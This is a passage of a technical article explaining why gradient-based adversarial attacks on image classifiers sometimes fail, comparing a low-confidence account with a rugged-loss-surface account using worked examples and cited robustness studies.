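# Why some inputs resist gradient-based adversarial attacks: low-confidence outputs and the shape of the loss surface

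## How gradient attacks work and what it means for one to fail

A gradient-based adversarial attack slightly changes an input that a machine-learning classifier labels correctly, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The input is usually an image, and the attack changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. To find the change, the attack computes the gradient of the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the attack moves the image in that direction.

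Gradient attacks succeed on most images against an undefended network. They fail on some inputs, and on many inputs to certain networks, leaving the predicted label unchanged. One explanation is that the attack raises the loss by making the classifier unsure among many classes without making it wrong. Another is that the loss surface around the input is shaped so that following the gradient doesn't lead to a misclassification.

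### Logits, loss and the logit gap

A classifier computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and the classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to that class. For example, if a network that sorts pictures into cat, dog and bird produces the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 for a picture of a cat, softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.665.

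The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, $-\log p_y$, or 0.41 for this picture. The logit gap, also called the margin, is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 1.0. The predicted label changes when the gap falls below zero. With three or more classes, cross-entropy has no such threshold. It depends on every logit, so the same loss can occur with a right or wrong label.

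An attacker's only goal is to change the predicted label, but the label jumps between classes and has no slope to follow between jumps, so the attack maximises a smooth surrogate loss instead. Cross-entropy is the common choice, and the main alternative is the margin loss, which is the negative of the logit gap. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the two do about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead in some cases. The choice of surrogate therefore probably explains failed attacks on only a minority of models or inputs, if it explains any.

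### What counts as an adversarial example

Let $x$ be an input that the classifier correctly labels as $y$. An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that the classifier labels as something other than $y$, where the size of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures size by the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a common setting for the small colour images in CIFAR-10, each value can change by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. The $\ell_2$ norm measures Euclidean length, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest barely change. The allowed inputs form a ball around $x$, which is shaped like a cube under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

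An adversarial example exists if and only if the smallest logit gap in the ball is negative, in which case the point with that gap is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) proved this for arbitrary classifiers. Finding that point is hard because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so nobody can search the whole ball.

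### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step to the edge of the $\ell_\infty$ ball:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The reasoning treats the network as roughly linear. If the logit gap were a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, moving each value by $\varepsilon$ against its weight would shrink the gap by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and weights of average size 0.02, the gap would shrink by 1.9, nearly twice the gap in the cat example. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax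 classifier to 99.9% using FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

Deep networks are only partly linear, and the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide halfway to the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

(Despite its name, the attack increases the loss.) Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces any point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, this is clipping. If a pixel starts at brightness 100, with $\varepsilon$ equal to 8 levels and $\alpha$ to 2, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, but the projection sets it back to 108, where it stays until the sign of its gradient changes.

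The sign function also discards the gradient's size. A gradient a thousand times smaller produces exactly the same step, so a small gradient doesn't weaken this form of PGD as long as its signs are right. The attack does stop if the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

Step size and step count have to suit each other. If the steps together cover less than $\varepsilon$, the attack cannot reach the edge of the ball, and if each step is too long, the image bounces between opposite faces. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) used ten steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255, and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) used the same proportions, ten steps of a quarter of the radius. Ten steps take little enough compute to run inside training, but they are a light test of a defence. To test defences, *Obfuscated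 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) ran attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps.

PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and careful testers repeat it from many points. Gowal and colleagues give a one-dimensional example that shows why. The margin loss rises on both sides of the input, but the predicted class changes only on the left. A run that starts on the right climbs to the right edge of the ball and stops there, at a point that is still correctly classified. The attack succeeds half the time with one random start and 75% of the time with two.

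How much restarts matter on real networks is an empirical question. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. However, they measured cross-entropy, and a network can assign different labels to two points with similar cross-entropy.

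### Adversarial training, and why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images the attack looks for perturbations that raise the loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

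For the inner maximisation in adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM, while Mądry and colleagues used PGD. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that adversarial training also smooths the loss around each image, so simple attacks on the trained network work nearly as well as complex ones.

Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained MNIST network, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, against attacks of increasing effort:

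| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row and only the search differs. Gowal and colleagues later tuned PGD further and lowered the MNIST model's accuracy on the group's public leaderboard to 88.21%.

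Each figure for a given attack is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under that attack. It is an upper bound on the share that is safe, because it includes every image with no adversarial example in its ball and may also include images whose adversarial examples the attack missed. One successful attack is enough to show that an image is vulnerable. Showing that it is safe requires a mathematical proof covering the whole ball, called a certificate, because any number of attacks can miss an adversarial example.

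The bound can be very loose. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested several published defences with a search that estimates slopes from finite differences instead of computing gradients. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 75% to under 10% for PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, while an adversarially trained network stayed close to its original 47%. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the risk that a particular attack measures "obscurity".

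### Two reasons for failure

When an attack fails on an input, either the perturbation ball contains no adversarial example or it contains one that the attack did not find. In the first case, the failure needs no further explanation. Low confidence and the shape of the loss surface are proposed explanations for the second case, so testing them requires independent evidence that an adversarial example exists.

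Evidence that a gradient attack missed existing adversarial examples often comes from a different attack. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 in two ways. Its accuracy under PGD was 5% after ordinary training and 56% after reinforcement learning, in which the network samples a label and earns a reward if the label is right. But adversarial examples made on the ordinary network also fooled the reinforcement-trained one, so PGD had missed many that existed. The paper attributes PGD's failure to gradients that are small and unstable in direction. Instability is the more convincing explanation, because a step based on the gradient's sign ignores its size.

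Some attacks fail because of how they were coded or run. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point on the attack's path even when an earlier point had flipped the label. They also point to published evaluations that stopped after 7 or 10 steps, before the attack had converged. Evaluators need to rule out such errors before attributing a failure to the network's output or its loss surface.

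### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), an early source for the term, applied it to defences whose models lack useful gradients, such as those that replace a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a gradient can also be useless because it is too small, is too noisy, or points in the wrong direction.

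Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking caused by a defence's design, not for masking that arises during training. They distinguish three kinds.

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They arise when a defence includes an operation with no usable derivative, or when rounding errors corrupt the calculation.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If the defence transforms each image at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one random draw may mislead on the next.
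- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, for example a defence that runs an image through a network many times over. The gradient shrinks towards zero or grows without limit on its way back to the pixels.

Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They judged that adversarial training with PGD does not obfuscate gradients.

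Masking can also appear in networks without a built-in defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found it in ordinary networks trained to tell filled bubbles on ballots from empty ones. Those networks were so confident that the computed gradient was often exactly zero.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, and attacks without access to the gradient may beat attacks that have it. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. The success rate may stop rising as $\varepsilon$ grows, or stay below 100% even when the attack can change the image without limit and so could turn it into a picture of something else. Any of these symptoms points to a failed search. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the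 absence of these symptoms proves little, because some cases of gradient obfuscation do not fit the list.

### The two accounts

On the low-confidence account, the attack succeeds in maximising the loss, but the point with the highest loss need not be misclassified. Suppose the ball around the cat picture contains a point with logits 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The probabilities there are 0.356, 0.322 and 0.322, so the loss has risen from 0.41 to 1.03 but the label is still "cat". Suppose the ball also contains a point with logits 1.0, 1.1 and −3.0. The label there is "dog", by 0.520 to 0.471, but the loss is only 0.75. An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly ends at the first point and misses the adversarial example. Robey and colleagues constructed a case of this kind and argued that the flaw lies in the surrogate loss, so even an ideal search would not fix it. Their example shows that this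 failure is possible, but not how often it happens in real networks.

On the loss-surface explanation, an attack fails because it never gets the loss as high as it could go. The input loss surface is the loss as a function of the input, with the weights held fixed. Where the surface is rugged, the gradient changes direction over short distances, and the attack wanders or gets stuck at a local maximum. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure of one-step attacks on certain networks to sharp curvature close to the images. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted a surface covered in spikes. Where the surface is flat, the gradient is small and changes little, and where it is completely flat, the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow.

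The accounts differ on what happened to the loss. If the attack reached a loss close to the highest in the ball and the label didn't change, the surrogate loss was a poor proxy for misclassification. If much higher losses were available nearby, the search failed to find them. One test is to change the surrogate loss and see whether the attack then succeeds, but this also changes the loss surface, so success doesn't show which of the two was the problem. Mahmood and colleagues got their attack to work by replacing cross-entropy with a difference of logits, on networks that had been at or near maximal confidence, the opposite of what the low-confidence account describes.

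We also can't tell which explanation applies from the term "gradient masking". Under the broad definition, a cross-entropy gradient counts as masking if it leads to a spread-out, correct output instead of an adversarial example, even though it is an accurate gradient of the loss.

### Two ambiguous terms

"Low confidence" can describe the output an attack produces or a tendency the model learned in training that affects its outputs on all inputs. A model can have one without the other. A network that is 99% confident on clean images may spread its probability across classes only under attack, while another may never exceed 70% confidence on any input and still change its prediction at the first step of an attack. Defining low confidence by a threshold makes the two harder to distinguish. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counts an input as low-confidence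 when no class has a probability of 0.9 or more, so the clean cat picture qualifies even before it is attacked.

"Loss landscape" can mean the loss as a function of the input or as a function of the weights, which training adjusts to reduce the loss. Mądry and colleagues briefly compare the two, likening the similar loss values at the maxima PGD finds over inputs to a folk belief that the minima training finds over weights also have similar values. A network's loss can be smooth over inputs and rugged over weights, or the reverse. Here "loss surface" means the surface over inputs unless the text specifies weights.

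## The low-confidence account, in which the loss rises but the label stays

According to the low-confidence account, an attack can raise the loss without changing the label because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. If most of the probability lost by the true class goes to one wrong class, the label flips, but if it spreads over several, the true class can still have the largest share.

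### The band of losses that fit either label

Take a classifier with $K$ classes. When it is right, the true class has the largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to 1, so its probability is at least $1/K$ and the loss is at most $\ln K$. When it is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true class. That leaves the true class with at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$:

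$$\text{wrong label} \Rightarrow L \ge \ln 2, \qquad \text{right label} \Rightarrow L \le \ln K$$

A loss below $\ln 2$ therefore guarantees a right label, and a loss above $\ln K$ guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong. This band runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and from 0.69 to 4.61 for a hundred classes. With two classes it has no width. *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022) makes the corresponding point about attacks: with two labels, maximising the wrong label's probability is the same problem as maximising cross-entropy, but with three labels the two problems can have different solutions.

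Suppose a picture of a cat has the first output below, and the ball around it contains points with the other two:

| Output (cat, dog, bird) | Loss | Entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 | cat |
| 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 1.02 | 1.10 | cat |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.86 | dog |

(Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out the output probabilities are. It ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable.) As in the earlier cat example, the output with the highest loss has the right label.

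Robey and colleagues compare an almost even spread over $K$ classes, where the true class is just ahead, with an almost even split between two classes, where the true class is just behind. As $K$ grows, the loss of the correct output rises without limit, while the loss of the wrong one stays near $\ln 2$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the example. Robey and colleagues explain the mismatch between loss and error by the fact that the surrogate loss is an upper bound on the classification error (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one). Lowering the bound in training forces the error down, but raising it in an attack need not raise the error.

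A point inside the band is not necessarily close to changing label. For a logit gap of $g$, the loss ranges from $\ln(1+e^{-g})$, when one other class has all the remaining probability, to $\ln(1+(K-1)e^{-g})$, when all the other classes are equally likely. With ten classes, an output that gives the true class just under 0.5 and each other class about 0.056 has a logit gap of nearly 2.2, but its loss is higher than that of some misclassified inputs.

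The gradient of cross-entropy explains how an attack can raise the loss without changing the label. A small rise in a wrong class's logit raises the loss in proportion to that class's current probability. In the cat example, raising the dog and bird logits by 0.1 each adds about 0.010 to the loss. Raising the dog logit alone by 0.15 adds only about 0.008, although it brings the label closer to flipping. But this balance changes once one wrong class becomes more probable than the others. At the output (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), a rise in the dog logit adds ten times as much to the loss as an equal rise in the bird logit, so further steps mostly raise the dog logit. The label therefore stays the same only if several wrong classes keep similar probabilities.

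The band also makes the account testable. Suppose an attack fails on an input that has an adversarial example, and the attack's final loss is below $\ln 2$. The adversarial example has a higher loss, so the failure comes from the search rather than the surrogate. If any point in the ball has a loss above $\ln K$, a perfect search always ends at a wrong label. Low confidence can therefore make a perfect search fail only when the highest loss in the ball lies inside the band.

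### An exact gradient that leads to a correct label

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give an example simple enough to check by hand. Their network has one layer, two input values $u$ and $v$, and three classes with the logits

$$z_0 = 0.2u + 0.8v, \qquad z_1 = 0.9u + 0.4v, \qquad z_2 = 0.3u + 0.9v$$

The network correctly labels the input $(-0.3, 0.05)$ as class 0, with a loss of 1.019. Suppose an attack can change each value by up to 0.2. The loss rises as $u$ increases and as $v$ decreases, so one FGSM step lands on the corner $(-0.1, -0.15)$. The loss there is 1.087, the highest in the ball, but the class probabilities are 0.337, 0.334 and 0.329, so the label is still correct. At the corner $(-0.1, 0.25)$ the loss is only 1.050, but class 2 has a probability of 0.355 and class 0 has 0.350, so that corner is an adversarial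 example.

The gradient is correct here. From every point in the ball, the loss rises towards the same corner, which the model still labels correctly, so extra steps and random restarts also end there. One step on the margin loss from the same input reaches the adversarial corner instead.

### Gradient traps in a trained network

Xia and colleagues looked for the same failure in a deep network. They adversarially trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, attacked it with PGD, and recorded how much the attack raised the loss for each image. Successful attacks generally raised the loss more, but some failed attacks raised it as much as some successful ones, or more.

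Xia and colleagues then took the ten failed attacks with the largest rises in loss and plotted the probability of every class as each attack progressed. No wrong class became dominant in any of them. They call this a gradient trap, meaning that the gradients are usable but lead to inputs that keep the same label.

The plots of class probabilities are better evidence than the overlap, because some overlap would appear even without traps. An image that starts close to the boundary can change label after a small rise in loss, while one that starts with high confidence can keep its label through a large rise. The plots show outputs of the predicted kind, but only for ten images chosen because their losses rose most. They don't show how common such outputs are, or whether those ten images had adversarial examples.

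Xia and colleagues treat traps as one of three sources of error in measured robustness. They start from the true risk, the share of inputs for which the model would mislabel some image that looks the same to a person. Each source of error corresponds to a compromise that makes this risk computable.

- $E_1$ comes from replacing all the images that look the same with a ball of fixed size, which leaves out some of them.
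- $E_2$ comes from replacing the label with a surrogate loss. The point with the highest loss in the ball may have the right label even though another point has a wrong one.
- $E_3$ comes from using a particular search method, which may not find the highest loss.

They assign gradient traps to $E_2$ and treat gradient masking as the extreme case of $E_3$. This use of "masking" is narrower than the broad definition. They also suggest that $E_2$ may be the only error that evaluators can remove completely, by choosing a better surrogate.

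The boundary between $E_2$ and $E_3$ is less clear than the list suggests, because a worse search sometimes succeeds where a better one fails. An attack that stops early may stop on an adversarial example that a longer run would have passed on its way to a trap. For that input, $E_3$ is negative. Attack code that returns only the last point, a fault that Pintor and colleagues found in four libraries, discards such examples.

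To measure the surrogate's effect, Xia and colleagues attacked five networks, one trained with standard adversarial training and four with variants of it. They used an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.024, about 6/255, and counted an image as robust only if it survived every attack. When they switched from cross-entropy alone to 22 surrogate losses, including margin and targeted losses, the share of robust images fell from 61.9% to 56.5% on the network with standard adversarial training. Across the five networks, it fell by 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points, so roughly one image in twenty had an adversarial example that the cross-entropy attacks had missed.

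Some of that fall may be due to extra attempts, since using 22 losses meant 110 attacks per image instead of 5. The strongest single attack with any loss lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points more than the strongest attack with cross-entropy. But a targeted attack aims at only one wrong class, so comparing single attacks understates what a set of targeted attacks can find. The surrogate's effect on these networks probably lies between this difference and the full fall. That is small compared with $E_1$, since only 3.5% of images on the standard network survived every attack after Xia and colleagues added attacks bounded by the $\ell_1$ norm, which limits the sum of the pixel changes.

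### Why adversarially trained networks are the likeliest place

A trap can occur only if the highest loss in the ball lies inside the band. Adversarial training makes this more likely because it lowers the highest loss that an attack can find around each training image. It also tends to produce less confident networks.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with normally trained networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were generally less confident, whether they were right or wrong, on both clean and attacked images. Two architectures had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training, so low confidence can come from a network's design as well as its training. One of these architectures normalises the network's features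 and final weights, and the other combines three networks.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, offer a theoretical reason. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and an input of a certain kind belongs to A with probability $z$. With unlimited data, ordinary training produces a network that predicts A with probability $z$. Now suppose that an attacker can always lower the true class's predicted probability by $\beta$. If the network predicts A with probability $\alpha$, its average loss under attack is

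$$-z\ln(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\ln(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

This moves the prediction towards 1/2. For example, if $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best prediction falls from 0.90 to 0.82. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained network's output has at least as much entropy as an ordinary network's.

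The result depends on strong assumptions: training reaches an equilibrium, the attacker is equally strong against both classes, and $\beta$ stays fixed while the prediction changes. Ledda and colleagues describe the theory as a compass for research. The theorem is also limited as support for the low-confidence account because it covers only two classes, the one case where the ambiguous band has no width. It gives a reason to expect lower confidence, but it can't show that lower confidence causes traps.

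Ledda and colleagues used more classes in their experiments, testing 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench. On clean images, 14 of the 15 and 7 of the 8 were underconfident overall, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence implied. The researchers then used PGD to push the entropy of each output as high and as low as possible, and called the difference the uncertainty span. Apart from one CIFAR-10 network whose gradients they considered unreliable, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where entropy can't exceed 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where the limit is 6.91.

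On four of the CIFAR-10 networks, the entropies the attack reached formed two clusters that the averages don't show, one near 0.1 and one near 1.6. An even spread over five classes would give an entropy of about 1.6. Some balls around CIFAR-10 images therefore contain inputs with widely spread outputs, while in others the attack could hardly raise the entropy. The low-confidence account could explain failures only on images in the high-entropy cluster.

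Low confidence on a clean image doesn't protect that image from attack. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after ordinary and adversarial training. Adversarial training produced smaller logits and smaller gaps between the two largest, many of them near zero. In the adversarially trained networks, images with large gaps were the most likely to keep their labels under attack. This fits the mathematics of the band, because a single close rival class makes a label easy to flip, while a trap needs several rival classes that rise together.

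On attacked training images, by contrast, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) found that a network was less certain when it was more robust. In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, they compared the network at its highest robust test accuracy with the same network at the end of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, when that accuracy had fallen. They measured certainty as the variance of the logits on adversarial examples made against the network itself. The correlation between lower certainty and robustness is compatible with both real robustness and an attack that ends in traps.

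*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* analyzed 19 networks trained to resist attacks and concluded that underconfidence and overconfidence both make estimates of robustness inaccurate. It also found that untargeted attacks turned images into only a limited number of wrong classes. An attack that rarely explores some classes could miss an adversarial example in one of them.

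### Attacks that aim for low confidence

Underconfidence attacks aim to lower a model's confidence without changing its label. For example, if a hospital sends uncertain cases to a doctor, an attacker can overload the doctor this way. These attacks show whether an attacker can reach low-confidence regions where the label is still correct.

According to Ledda and colleagues, the first work on attacking uncertainty estimates, in 2021, lowered the confidence of correct predictions and raised that of wrong ones without changing the labels. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) formulates the underconfidence attack as minimising the largest class probability, subject to a correct label and an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the perturbation. A solution with probability spread evenly over the wrong classes is the same kind of point as a gradient trap, but here the attacker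 is trying to reach it.

*Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks* (Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak et al., 2026) introduced two such attacks. One makes a pair of classes about equally likely, and the other, ConfSmooth, spreads uncertainty over all the classes. In the ideal case, with ten classes, the first produces a cross-entropy of about 0.69 and the second about 2.30. Both outputs can keep the right label, and their losses lie at opposite ends of the ambiguous band. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would favour ConfSmooth's target if both targets were reachable within the ball.

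Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' attacks outperformed earlier underconfidence attacks in 14 of 15 combinations, across seven datasets and six architectures. They report that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable, whereas Ledda and colleagues conclude that such networks resist attacks on their uncertainty. The conclusions differ partly because the comparisons differ. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training helps relative to ordinary training, and their spans of up to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 still leave an attacker considerable room.

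Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also trained networks on their underconfidence attacks. These networks resisted misclassification attacks about as well as adversarially trained networks, or better, with half as many gradient steps in training. A likely reason is that an output split between two classes lies next to the boundary between them, so defending against either kind of attack also defends against the other. This makes the low-confidence account harder to apply in practice, because correctly classified low-confidence points may often lie close to adversarial examples. An attack that deviates slightly from its path could then reach a nearby adversarial example by chance.

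### The low entropy of successful attacks

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks misclassified many PGD examples from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with very low output entropy, meaning they were confidently wrong. If attacks drove outputs into low-confidence regions, the entropy would be high. Across seven attacks at two strengths, those that raised the loss most also tended to produce the lowest entropy.

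This pattern comes mainly from attacks that worked. Ma and colleagues designed their defence for networks without adversarial training, and PGD reduced their undefended ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to zero. Because no attacks failed, the entropy of the attacked images can't show what failed attacks look like. The gradient of cross-entropy also predicts the pattern. Once one wrong class pulls ahead, further steps favour it, and the attack can raise the loss far above $\ln K$ with nearly all the probability on that class.

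Successful attacks don't always produce low-entropy outputs. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two of the attacks that Ma and colleagues tested, make subtler changes, and the entropy of their examples was closer to that of clean images. Grabinski and colleagues found that under PGD, normally trained CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when wrong than when right, but adversarially trained networks were much less prone to this. The objection therefore limits the low-confidence account to networks where attacks often fail, and the account was already most plausible there.

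Another experiment by Ma and colleagues supports the account. They attacked their own defence after adding an entropy term to the attack's objective, so that it tried to raise both the loss and the entropy. A small weight on entropy made the attack stronger, but a large weight made it weaker. They explain that the gradients of the loss and the entropy point in similar directions early on and later diverge. Moving from a confident, correct output towards an even spread of probability raises both. Past a certain point, flipping the label means concentrating probability on one wrong class, which lowers the entropy.

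But high entropy can also be a symptom of a failed search. Zou and colleagues measured entropy under attack separately for correct and wrong predictions. Their reinforcement-trained network had higher entropy than both the ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and it stayed less certain even when it was wrong. They attribute this to the same small, unstable gradients that they blame for PGD's failure: a wrong class's logit rises only slowly, so the attack runs out of steps before any class dominates. (Their adversarially trained network is a weak comparison, since PGD fooled it as often as the ordinary one.)

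On that reading, a spread-out output shows where the attack stalled, though higher losses existed nearby. The ten outputs that Xia and colleagues plotted could have arisen either way. Telling the two explanations apart would require searching the same balls for a higher cross-entropy and, separately, for a wrong label.

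## The rugged-surface account, in which the gradient points the wrong way

If the rugged-surface account is right, searching those balls would find a higher cross-entropy than the attack reached. The attack would have missed it because a gradient gives the slope only at a single point.

### How far a gradient can be trusted

Suppose an attack takes a step of length $s$ along the gradient, whose length is $G$. Suppose also that the surface bends downwards along the step, so that the slope falls at a rate $\kappa$, the curvature. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in loss:

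$$\Delta L \approx Gs - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2$$

The first term is how much the loss would rise if the slope were constant, and the second is how much curvature reduces that rise. The loss rises only if $\kappa s < 2G$, and it rises most when $\kappa s = G$. A gradient step therefore helps reliably only while the curvature times the step length is small compared with the gradient's magnitude. The same holds for PGD's sign step, which moves every pixel value by $\alpha$. Its linear term is $\alpha$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and its curvature term grows with $\alpha^2$.

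Where the surface is smooth and the gradient isn't zero, a short enough step always meets the condition. Meeting it makes each step useful, but an attack made of very short steps climbs the nearest peak, however low, so it can still fail.

Many image classifiers have logits that are piecewise linear in the input, so the logits have no curvature inside a piece and their slopes change suddenly at the borders. For these networks, $\kappa$ is best read as the average change in slope over the length of the step.

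### A slow trend with a fast ripple

Take an input with a single value $x$, which an attack can move between −1 and 1. The clean input is at 0, and the loss changes from its clean value by

$$\Delta L(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$$

Suppose the label flips once the loss has risen by 0.7. The trend raises the loss by 2 from one end of the ball to the other, while the ripple never shifts it by more than 0.1. On a plot of the whole ball, the ripple would look like a slight roughness on a straight line. The slope, however, is

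$$1 + 5\cos(50x)$$

which ranges from −4 to 6 and has the wrong sign at 44% of the points in the ball. In general, a ripple of height $b$ and frequency $k$ adds up to $bk$ to the slope and up to $bk^2$ to the curvature. A ripple too small to matter for the loss can therefore control the gradient if it is fast enough. Here the curvature reaches 250, so even where the slope is steepest, a step of 0.024 is enough to make $\kappa s$ as large as $G$. That is a fifth of the length of one ripple.

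An attack that starts at the clean input and takes very short steps stops at $x = 0.035$, where the loss has risen by only 0.13. The loss is highest in the ball near $x = 0.915$, where it has risen by 1.01.

Restarts help because some starting points lie next to a high peak. With very short steps, a single random start flips the label about 20% of the time, and at least one of ten starts succeeds about 90% of the time.

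Averaging reduces the ripple more directly. If the attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to $x$ and averages the slope over many draws, the ripple's contribution shrinks from 5 to 0.22. The averaged slope then lies between 0.78 and 1.22, so it has the right sign everywhere.

Larger steps also average out the ripple, but more crudely. If the attack moves by 0.05 times the slope, its steps range from −0.2 to 0.3, and many are longer than a ripple. Each lands at a more or less arbitrary point on the ripple, so the ripple's effects roughly cancel over many steps, while the trend adds about 0.05 per step. Larger steps help PGD less, because its sign step is the same for a slope of 6 as for a slope of 0.1, and a sign step of fixed length can bounce between two points indefinitely.

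An attack can also compare losses at distant points instead of using the slope. Between $x - 0.25$ and $x + 0.25$, the trend adds 0.5 to the loss, and the ripple can change that by at most 0.2. If ruggedness explains a failure, then gradient-free attacks and attacks that use averaging should both do better than PGD, even with the same surrogate loss.

### k-winners-take-all, a network made discontinuous on purpose

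One defence tests these predictions unusually well because its designers set out to make the gradient useless. Each layer of a network passes its outputs through an activation function, usually ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. In their most robust networks, $k$ was a tenth of the number of outputs in the layer.

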